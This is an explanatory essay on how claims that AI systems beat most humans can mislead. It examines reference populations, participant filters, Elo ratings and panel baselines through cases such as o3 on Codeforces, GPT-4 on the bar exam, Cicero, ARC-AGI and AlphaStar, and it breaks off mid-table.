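# Pitfalls in claims that an AI system beats most humans

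## What is being claimed when an AI is said to beat most humans?

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, one of the company's language models, reached a rating of 2724 on Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests. That rating put o3 at the 99.8th percentile. A percentile-of-humans claim like this one says that an AI system does better than a given percentage of some group of people. Developers and researchers make such claims about games, programming, medical diagnosis and many other tasks. The claims are appealing because most people don't know what a rating of 2724 is worth but have some idea of what it would mean to beat 99.8% of people.

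That idea may be wrong, though, and a reader needs several more facts before the figure means much:

- Whom the percentage counts. OpenAI compared o3 with the active participants on the Codeforces leaderboard, not with people in general or with professional programmers.
- Whether o3 competed against those people. It did not. OpenAI ran the model on the problems of twelve past contests and estimated a rating from the places its scores would have earned.
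- How good the people are, and how far above the model the best of them stand.
- How many contests or games the figure rests on.
- What time, tools and number of attempts each side had.

Even the developer can describe the same results in ways that give different impressions. OpenAI writes in its appendix that "the very best human competitors remain much stronger than o3", but in its conclusion that its models improved until they "nearly match the best humans in the world".

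A player at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of a group, called the reference population. For Codeforces, the size of this group is roughly known. A user who posts as 123gjweq2 counted 89,352 active users in 2024, where "active" means at least six contests in total and at least one in the last six months. Of these users, 0.2%, or about 180 people, would rank above o3, which fits OpenAI's estimate that the model would be among the top 200.

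A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the task given to the AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a good baseline as one in which a large sample of people does the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The researchers then calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. Existing baselines often fall well short of this. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 of them and concluded that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many studies had too few people, or in effect gave the people and the models different tasks.

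The opponent pool is the set of people or programs that the AI system actually played against. It is easy to confuse with the reference population, which can be very different. For example, a game-playing system might play fifty people, and its developer might then announce that it beats some percentage of a hundred thousand. o3 did not play against anyone on Codeforces, so its opponent pool was empty.

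### Four claims that sound alike

"Beats most humans" can mean that a system is better than the average person, most people in some group, most experts, or the best person.

Being "better than the average person" at a specialised skill means little, because most adults cannot read a chest X-ray or write a computer program at all. A system that does either one badly is already ahead of them. "Average" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the median or the mean. By 123gjweq2's count, the median Codeforces rating is 1143 and the mean is 1205, because a few very strong contestants pull the mean up. A program rated 1180 would be better than most active users but below the mean.

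A percentile tells you what share of a group someone outperforms, so the strength of the claim depends on the group. People who enter programming contests for fun are already much better at them than the public. Narrowing that group further, eventually to experts alone, changes the percentile each time. The table applies 123gjweq2's percentiles to o3's rating of 2724.

| Reference population | Approximate size | Share ranked below o3 |
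| --- | --- | --- |
| All active Codeforces users | 89,352 | 99.8% |
| Users with a rating of 2400 or more | 715 | about 75% |
| Users with a rating of 3000 or more | 63 | 0% |

(The 75% is a rough figure. Rounding in the published percentiles leaves room for anything between about two thirds and four fifths.)

The same model, with the same rating, beats nearly everyone and most experts but none of the elite. "Better than most experts" is a reasonable claim here, but it needs a definition of "expert", which whoever makes the claim usually chooses.

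A percentile also doesn't measure how far apart contestants are. In late 2024, when a Codeforces user posted *Codeforces rating distribution*, the site's top contestant, tourist, had a rating of 4009. The model was 1,581 points above the median user and 1,285 points below tourist. The first gap spans almost fifty percentile points and the second spans 0.2, though the two gaps are not very different in rating points.

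"Better than the best person" was therefore false of o3, but it has been true of later systems in some contests. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, from The Decoder, describes an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, where the world's best competitive programmers compete. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points. The human runner-up scored 4,300. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that another system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The top human score was 498.27.

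Unlike the AtCoder result, the IOI result compares the system only with school students. Each country sends up to four students who have not yet started university (Lee, 2024), and the 2026 contest drew nearly 400 participants, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Beating the best of them is remarkable, but it doesn't show how the system compares with the strongest adults. Burnell and colleagues also point out that it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around the maximum of a sample. Adding or removing one exceptional person can change the best score a lot while barely changing the median.

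### Direct and indirect comparison

In a direct comparison, the AI system plays against people or competes beside them. At AtCoder, for example, the system and the finalists worked on the same problems at the same event. OpenAI's figure for o3 comes from an indirect comparison, in which the system's test score is compared with scores that people obtained on another occasion.

Indirect comparison is cheaper and covers far more people, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the activity. Contest programmers work independently, so a model that attempts last year's problems faces much the same task as last year's contestants did, provided that it has not seen the solutions and works under the same limits. In a game against an opponent, most of the difficulty comes from the opponent's moves, so having a poker program replay professionals' old hands would not show how well it does against them.

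A direct comparison with a few dozen opponents covers only a small part of any reference population. Extending the results to everyone else requires some way to connect them, usually a rating.

The Elo rating, which the physics professor and chess master Arpad Elo created in the 1960s, is a number for playing strength. Elo defined it so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected result. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then for player A

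expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. When two players have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each player's expected score is 0.5. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* in *Chance*. A 200-point lead halves the exponent, so the odds are the square root of 10, or about 3.16, to 1. This gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 3.16/4.16, or about 76%.

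An expected score of 76% over a hundred games might mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Elo's formula does not distinguish the two because, as the chess site Lichess explains, it predicts only an expected score, not how often draws occur. The scale is a convention. Lecture material in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) derives the same curve from scratch and finds that a 75% chance of winning requires a lead of 0.477 in the underlying units, which is multiplied by 400 to give 191 points.

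Ratings are useful for percentile-of-humans claims because the odds multiply. Suppose A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200 points. The formula gives A odds of 10 to 1 against C, even if A and C have never met. A developer can therefore test a system against a few rated players, work out its rating, and predict how it would do against every other player on the list. These predictions hold only if strength carries over from one opponent to the next in this way.

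Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, adapted Elo ratings for contests that have no head-to-head games. The difference between two contestants' ratings gives the probability that one finishes above the other. Taken literally, the 1,285-point gap between o3 and tourist means that o3 would finish ahead in about one contest out of 1,600.

A rating is also meaningful only within the pool of competitors that produced it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Anthropic a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on the answers of competing models. Because every competitor on Arena is a model, the rating cannot be converted into a percentage of humans beaten, and its resemblance to a middling chess rating is a coincidence.

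### Where the claims turn up

Claims that an AI system beats most humans are most visible in product announcements. When Together AI released DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a small programming model, it published a table comparing the model with its rivals, which listed a Codeforces rating of 1936 and a percentile of 95.3. A buyer who has never heard of Codeforces can still understand the percentile.

In forecasts the human comparison is often hidden inside a definition. People argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and most definitions of AGI contain a reference population:

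- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult".
- Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set their "Competent" level at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and their "Expert" level at the 90th. They count only adults who have the skill in question, so that a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English.
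- Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

Whether an AI system beats most humans can depend entirely on which humans it is compared with. A system that translates Latin about as well as a weak second-year student would score near the top of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, because hardly anyone in the sample reads Latin. Among adults who read Latin, it might score below the median. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it has reached human level at translating Latin.

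Safety evaluations also compare AI systems with humans. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer may compare its answers with those of human experts. A careless baseline can then make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for statistics on human performance wherever a human baseline exists.

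### From a benchmark score to a statement about people

In 2024 the journal *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The article itself, which drew on that year's AI Index, made the more cautious claim that AI systems "very nearly match or exceed" human performance in reading comprehension, image classification and competition-level mathematics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the headline in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, and her objection applies to many other claims.

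Researchers name a benchmark, which is a set of test questions, after the ability they hope it tests, such as "reading comprehension". Mitchell calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic" and argues that when a model beats the human score on the benchmark, the result concerns only those questions, but the headline presents it as a statement about how well machines and people read.

Mitchell gives four reasons why the replacement can fail. The questions and answers may have been in the model's training data. The model may have trained on similar items and be reusing their patterns instead of reasoning more generally. It may have found a shortcut. One system that classified skin cancers from photographs, for example, relied partly on whether a ruler was in the picture, since photographs of malignant tumours more often included one. Finally, a good score may not predict good real-world performance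 as it does for people. This last reason seems the most important for percentile-of-humans claims. A person who does well on a reading test can usually also read a contract, and the test is informative about people because of that correlation, which someone has to establish separately for a machine.

An earlier paper, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), made a related criticism. It examined benchmarks for language understanding and found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. It added that the same evidence could not show that humans were still better, a point sceptics tend to omit. Flaws in a comparison are a reason to make a better one, but they don't show that the machine is worse.

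*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies Mitchell's argument to claims about AGI: performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and whoever makes the claim chooses the set. The paper also gives the best reply, which is that if a system produces expert-grade work across a wide range of paid cognitive jobs, insisting on some further kind of generality begins to look like metaphysics. That reply has become stronger since 2024, while benchmarks have become less useful as a guide. Stanford HAI reports that AI systems now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years.

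In one respect, these concerns apply less to the programming results than to a reading test. The problems at the AtCoder finals and the 2026 IOI were new, so no model could have memorised the answers, and the claim is about the contest itself. But it is a mistake to restate "the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces" as "better than 99.8% of programmers", because solving short, self-contained puzzles is not the same as working as a programmer. OpenAI's researchers tested the models separately on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, to find out whether the skill carried over.

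## Which people does the percentage count?

Suppose a games website has 10,000 registered players and an AI system ranks above 9,000 of them. Its developer can say that it beats 90% of players. But 4,000 of those 9,000 tried one game and never came back. If the developer leaves them out, the system ranks above 5,000 of the remaining 6,000 players, and the figure falls to 83%, even though the system hasn't changed and the same 1,000 people still rank above it.

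A participant filter is a rule, such as "played more than one game", that determines which people the percentage counts. Filters can raise or lower the percentage. The other rows of this table apply different filters to the same imaginary website.

| Filter | People removed | Of whom below the system | Share beaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |
| Drop people who played once | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 of 6,000 (83%) |
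| Drop accounts that cheated with software | 200 | 0 | 9,000 of 9,800 (92%) |
| Drop people inactive for six months | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 of 5,000 (90%) |

To get the general rule, let p be the share of everyone that the system beats, f the share of everyone that the filter removes, and b the share of the removed people who rank below the system. Then

new share = (p − b × f) / (1 − f)

The system ranks above 90% of all players, including all of the 40% who played once. Removing those one-time players lowers the figure to (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 83%. However many people are removed, the percentage falls if they were more likely than everyone else to rank below the system and rises if they were less likely. Removing half the website's players can therefore leave the figure unchanged, while removing 2% of them can move it by about two points.

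All of these filters are defensible. Someone who lost a single game while learning the rules has not shown how well they can play, and most people who hear that a program "beats 90% of players" imagine players who know the game. Results from accounts that cheat with software don't reflect human skill. Codeforces' six-contest minimum for active users is a similar filter. But everyone who has ever tried the game is also a real group, and 90% is the correct figure for that group. A filter becomes a problem when a developer chooses it after seeing which one gives the best number, or when other people repeat the number without mentioning the filter.

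### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the argument over its bar exam percentile still shows very clearly how much the reference population matters. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out where the 90th-percentile figure came from. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the figure. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. It mentioned a percentile chart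 from a recent exam, "generally available online", on which GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile.

The charts that fit this description came from Illinois, which holds the exam in February and July. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most of the people who sit the exam in February are there because they failed in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. The median February score was about 264, against about 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

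| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The first two rows use charts that Illinois published. The last two are estimates, because nobody publishes the distribution of scores for first-time takers. Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, took the mean (287.6) from official data and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. Martínez then removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark, to estimate the distribution for those who passed.

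That last step is a participant filter, and the formula above reproduces it. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, all of them below GPT-4, which beats 62% of the whole group. So among those who passed it beats (0.62 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which matches its figure for a score of 300.)

The 15th percentile for essays is the least reliable number in the table. Martínez assumed that everyone with an essay score below 135 had failed the exam and excluded them. Some of them pass, because a strong multiple-choice score makes up for weak essays. GPT-4's essays would probably rank a little higher among the people who actually passed.

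OpenAI's wording was not exactly false, since people who sit the exam in February are test takers, but few readers would have guessed that most of them had already failed it. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez prefers a comparison with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to show how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion.

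Martínez seems right about the first-time takers. The comparison with people who passed is useful too, but it's easy to misread because the 45th percentile sounds like a poor result. It means that GPT-4 did about as well on the exam as a middling new lawyer, which was remarkable for a language model in early 2023. The percentile doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would do legal work. As Martínez points out, the exam doesn't cover the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions isn't part of a lawyer's usual work.

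Martínez also reran the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original trials. The essay result is harder to trust, because the original graders did not report using the official marking guidelines and had no training in grading this exam. When the prompt simply told GPT-4 to answer the question, its multiple-choice score was at about the 48th percentile of people who passed, but worked examples and more careful instructions raised it to about the 82nd. Changing the prompt affected the percentile more than changing the comparison group from February takers to July takers.

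### Cicero and the one-game players

The filter in the bar exam case was hidden, but Meta stated its filter openly when it announced Cicero, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player needs allies and has to guess which of them are lying. Cicero used a language model to negotiate and a planning algorithm to choose its moves.

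Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered Cicero anonymously in 40 "blitz" games in an online league between August and October 2022. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes. Cicero played against 82 different people and ranked "in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game".

What did the words "who played more than one game" do to that result? Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, list the average score and number of games of every participant, so anyone can apply other filters and see:

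| Minimum number of games | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Share of the others below Cicero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 89% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 93% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 94% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 94% |

Meta's filter removed 37 people, of whom six ranked above Cicero and 31 below. This improved Cicero's place only slightly, from the top 12% to the top 9%. Stricter filters would have given nearly the same result.

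The filter is also easy to justify, because a single game of Diplomacy is a very noisy measure of skill. The five highest averages belong to people who played once, and so do 13 of the 14 averages of zero. Some of the people at the top were probably lucky, and some of those at the bottom may have been good players who had a bad game. Leaving out people who played once makes the ranking more reliable, though only 45 people remain.

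Players who "played more than one game" were not necessarily experienced, because the list counts only games in which Cicero took part. (The human totals add up to 240, or six opponents in each of 40 games.) The group can therefore exclude a veteran of hundreds of Diplomacy games who met Cicero once and include a beginner who met it three times. The league did have some regulars. Eighteen people met Cicero at least five times, and two of them met it eleven times. One of those two averaged 35%, well above Cicero's 25.8%, and was the only person with five or more games to finish ahead of it. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league, in which six of the 21 participants played at least five games. None of this shows how the league's players compare with Diplomacy players in general, and people who sign up for fast online games with strangers are a distinct group.

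Bakhtin and colleagues also report that Cicero scored more than double the human average, 25.8% against 12.4%. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so a higher score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%. Cicero scored 1.8 times that, which is still a strong result but less striking than "more than double".

Meta kept the filter in the summary on its website, but the press did not always include it. Popular Science's *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reported that Cicero had "placed in the top 10 percent of players across 40 games", which is slightly wrong, since it placed tenth out of 83. The omission did little harm because the filter barely changed Cicero's percentile. On the bar exam, mistaking one group of test takers for another would have put a reader off by more than twenty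 percentile points.

For a later experiment, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) recruited players on Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that they would be playing against a bot. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but each game had only two to four people in it, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. Those copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if every seat had had the same chance of winning, they would have won about 14 games.

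Comparing how people and Cicero did with the same country gives more convincing evidence. Cicero had the higher average with all seven countries, although some of the margins were small. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) and people with 1.0. As Italy, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero is better than people at strategy and worse at diplomacy. When trying to persuade a person to change a move, other people succeeded 21.1% of the time and Cicero 10.9%. It was therefore fair to say that Cicero beats most Diplomacy players, but not that it negotiates better than most of them.

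### Experts tested in their own specialties

Bar candidates and online Diplomacy players are fairly broad groups. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) chose a much narrower one for the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a benchmark of 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. They tested expert virologists on questions from each person's own specialisms and let them use the internet. The experts answered 22.1% of their questions correctly on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

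The researchers compared o3 with each expert on the questions chosen for that expert, and the 94% is the share of these comparisons that o3 won. Different experts answered different questions, so the researchers could not rank o3 in a single list of scores. Suppose one virologist gets 30% on a hard set and o3 gets 35%, while another gets 40% on an easier set and o3 gets 38%. Then o3 has beaten the first virologist and lost to the second, even though its score was higher on the second set.

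This is a demanding way to test a model. If everyone took the same exam, an expert on influenza would lose marks on questions about other viruses, which would favor a model that knows a little about everything. Here each expert answered questions on familiar topics, so it's hard to dismiss the result by saying that the researchers picked weak opponents. But the result doesn't show that o3 was reliable. It got more than half of the questions wrong, on a test so difficult that the experts got nearly four-fifths of theirs wrong. A virologist in a laboratory can also repeat a failed experiment and look at what happens, which a written test doesn't allow.

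### Scores that no single person achieved

Sometimes the human figure in a comparison doesn't describe any individual. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark released in 2025, consists of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve 100% of the tasks. Readers can easily mistake this figure for an ordinary person's score and wrongly conclude that any AI system scoring below 100% is worse than an ordinary person.

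Neither conclusion follows. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people on a large pool of candidate tasks. They kept a task only if at least two people solved it, or solved part of it, within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task on average, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. The 100% is therefore a panel baseline, meaning that it combines the successes of many people, and the rule for keeping tasks guaranteed it.

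A panel can solve far more tasks than its individual members do. Suppose that ten people try every task and that each has a 50% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that none of them solves it is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 in 1,024. So about 99% of the tasks will be solved by at least two people, although each person scores only 50%. If each person had a 30% chance, the figure would still be about 85%. Even a task that only one person in ten can solve has about a one-in-four chance of being solved by at least two of the ten.

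Chollet and colleagues also publish individual success rates. Across all candidate tasks, including those they later discarded, people solved 62% of the 13,405 test grids they attempted. On the tasks they kept, the rate was 66% of attempted grids, or 75% when calculated task by task. They counted an attempt only if someone looked at the task for more than five seconds, so very quick skips don't lower these rates. By any of these measures, an AI system that scored 85% would do better than the average member of the panel but worse than the panel as a whole.

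In this case, a careless reading makes the AI system look worse than it is. The percentile claims about the bar exam overstated performance, and both errors should be judged equally strictly.

The human score for the older ARC-AGI-1 came from a different procedure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the benchmark's private evaluation tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. Two people can't represent the public, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that ARC-AGI-1 lacked a reliable human baseline. *H-ARC* (2024) tested online participants on the benchmark's public tasks, with about ten people per task and three attempts each, and found that 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. That figure isn't comparable to the 98% that one person scored alone, because it counts a task as solved if any of the roughly ten people who tried it succeeded.

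Panels do have a proper use. *H-ARC* rightly argues that if each task is solved by at least one person without special training, the tasks are not broken or impossible, and a machine that fails has failed at something people can do. But the combined results of a group of people should be compared with the combined results of a group of machines. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the submissions together solved 49% of the private tasks, but the best program solved only 20%, so the combined score doesn't describe a typical program.

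ARC-AGI-3, the next version, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which studied 458 people, again reports that the games are "100% solvable by humans", because at least two people beat each one. The foundation has also published results for 25 of the games, and most attempts failed. Members of the public finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players beat the easiest game, and two of fourteen beat the hardest.

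ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many moves a player needs. The standard for each level was originally the second-best human player. After almost a million submissions on the public games, ARC Prize replaced it with the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach. The median is clearly better, but a system still has to beat every level of every game to score 100%, and few of the people in the study could have done that.

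### Who turns up, and how hard they try

Researchers can test only the members of a group who are willing to take part, and those people may not resemble the rest of the group. According to ARC Prize, the ARC-AGI-2 participants were members of the public in San Diego who could spare 90 minutes to solve puzzles in a conference room. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, education in mathematics or experience with programming and puzzles, which makes it less likely that a different mix of people would have changed the result much. On the bar exam or the virology test, a different mix almost certainly would, because scores there depend mostly on training.

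Pay can also affect the percentage. The ARC-AGI-2 participants received $115 to $150 for a session and another $5 for each task they solved. That is generous compared with most online studies, and it gave people a reason to answer correctly, but also to skip hard tasks. Successful solutions took a median of 2.2 minutes, so a person who spent ten minutes solving one puzzle could have solved about four others and earned $20 instead of $5. Most participants worked through the tasks in order, as the researchers had asked, so perhaps this didn't happen often. To the extent it did, the success rates understate what people could do if they had to finish every task.

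Some comparisons involve people who had no reason to try. A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT with doctors who answer strangers' questions on Reddit, an online forum. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, against 22% of the doctors', and found 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, downloaded and read the answers. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. When someone from a family opposed to vaccines asked where to find information, the doctor told them to see their GP, who would "sort you out bro". Another person, who was worried about having pancreatic cancer, got only a single question in reply, asking why they thought so.

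These doctors were presumably answering in their spare time, with no duty to the person asking, and might have written something very different for a patient in their own clinic. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT's answers were better than the replies people were getting on that forum, but weak evidence that ChatGPT could give better advice than a doctor who was trying. Wei and colleagues found in their review that studies often document their human participants poorly, so readers can't always tell which kind of baseline a study used.

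Collins still thinks the comparison has some value, because "AI doesn't always have to be great to be better". When people discuss whether AI should take over a task, they tend to compare it with an ideal professional, who is knowledgeable, patient and never in a hurry. Real professionals vary, and many are tired or busy. If the question is whether a tool would improve on what people get now, the right baseline is the service they actually get.

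This is correct as long as the baseline matches the decision. For someone whose only alternative is a two-line reply from a stranger, the Reddit doctors are the right people to count. A hospital considering replacing some of its consultations needs to know how the system compares with its own doctors, who have the patient's records and are paid to read them.

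## How strong were the opponents, and could they learn from losing?

By the Elo formula, a chess player rated 2835 should score 55% against a champion rated 2800 and 99% against a club player rated 2037. Because a win rate depends on the opponent as well as the player, "wins 99% of its games" means little until the developer says who the opponents were.

When opponents differ in strength, the win rate also depends on how many games are played against each. If the player rated 2835 plays 90 games against the club player and 10 against the champion, the expected overall score is about 95%. If those two numbers are swapped, it is about 59%.

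Many online games match people with opponents of similar strength, which makes win rates even harder to interpret. Once a player's rating has settled, the player wins about half the time, whether the rating is high or low. A 52% win rate could belong to a beginner or to someone close to the top, so the rating is a much better measure of skill in these games.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players collect resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. In the summer of 2019, Google's AI company DeepMind had its program AlphaStar play on Battle.net, the game's official online service. *Nature* published the results that October.

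Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that DeepMind had little control over whom AlphaStar played. Players could opt in to the experiment, and most did. Battle.net's automatic matchmaking then chose AlphaStar's opponents and the maps. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so players who had opted in did not know which of their opponents was the program.

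Each StarCraft player controls one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaStar agent for each race, and the final version of each agent played 30 games. AlphaStar won 61 of these 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. It must be very good to win 68% of its games against high-ranking players.

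On Battle.net's rating scale, which resembles Elo, AlphaStar's agents reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings fall in Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven leagues. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. The ranked players were about 90,000 people on the European server who had played enough in recent months to be placed in a league, so about 180 of them would still have been ahead of AlphaStar.

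AlphaStar played only a tiny fraction of the 90,000 players, but some direct evidence suggests that its ratings were a good guide to how it would do against the rest. Battle.net's model uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often each should win, and AlphaStar's results closely matched those predictions.

The trial is therefore good evidence about ranked players in general. It also shows that beating *most* of them was not very hard, because an earlier version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate recorded human games ranked above 84% of players.

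The trial is much weaker evidence about the best professionals. To check their rating method, the researchers applied it to 200 recent games by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised the project, and got 6,334, higher than the rating of any of the three agents. If the ratings are comparable, the paper's own formula gives TLO a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent and an 81% chance of beating the Zerg agent. An earlier version of AlphaStar beat TLO and another professional in 2018, but with looser limits on its speed. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

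DeepMind kept AlphaStar's accounts anonymous to measure how it did against people playing normally. But during an earlier round of testing, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. They watched the replays and saw actions that a person would find very difficult or impossible. DeepMind ended that round early and later switched accounts regularly.

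Anonymity made the measurement cleaner, but it also stopped people from preparing for AlphaStar and using their losses to find better strategies against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". There were hints that such exploitation might have been a problem. In DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz says, "I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses."

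### Table tennis, from beginners to professionals

If a developer can choose the opponents, the simplest way to avoid a misleading average is to choose people of several skill levels and report each level separately. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, for a robot built at Google DeepMind. A professional coach first played 59 volunteers and sorted them into beginner, intermediate, advanced and "advanced+" levels. The researchers then invited 29 people from across these levels to play three games each against the robot.

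| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate players | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and advanced+ players | 0% | 34% |
| Everyone | 45% | 49% |

The 45% in the last row depends on which players were invited. The percentages fit a group of seven beginners, eleven intermediate players and eleven people at the two advanced levels. If the researchers had invited twenty beginners, six intermediate players and three advanced ones, the same robot would probably have won about 80% of its matches.

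The other rows don't have this problem, and they clearly support the conclusion that the robot played like an intermediate amateur. D'Ambrosio and colleagues describe it in almost those words. Someone who read only "human level" in the title might have imagined a much better player, or wondered how a robot that lost to every advanced player could be at human level.

The robot could not serve, so the human always served, and a point counted only after the robot had returned the serve. The results are therefore mainly about rallies. The researchers also ran a smaller study with five people in which the serve alternated.

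Each match had three games, and the robot won the first against every beginner and every intermediate player. If the matches had ended there, its record against intermediate players would have been 100% instead of 55%, and it would have looked like an advanced player. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that people needed a game to get used to an unfamiliar bat and a loud, rather intimidating opponent.

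Some players then worked out how to beat the robot. It was bad at returning balls with underspin (backward rotation, which makes the ball float and then drop off the bat). Its return rate was about 50% when the ball had some underspin and fell quickly to zero as the spin increased. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments after the second and third games were significantly more likely to have won, and they also tended to be more skilled. Beginners mostly didn't find the weakness, and some intermediate players found it but couldn't hit the shots needed to exploit it. The robot also adapted its choice of shots to each player, and its results against intermediate players improved again in the third game.

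Table tennis robots have improved a lot since then. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that in April 2025, Sony's robot Ace won three of its five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against players from Japan's professional league. Ace could serve, and it played by the official rules with a few changes for safety. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played a new series against eight professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once.

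| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
| --- | --- | --- |
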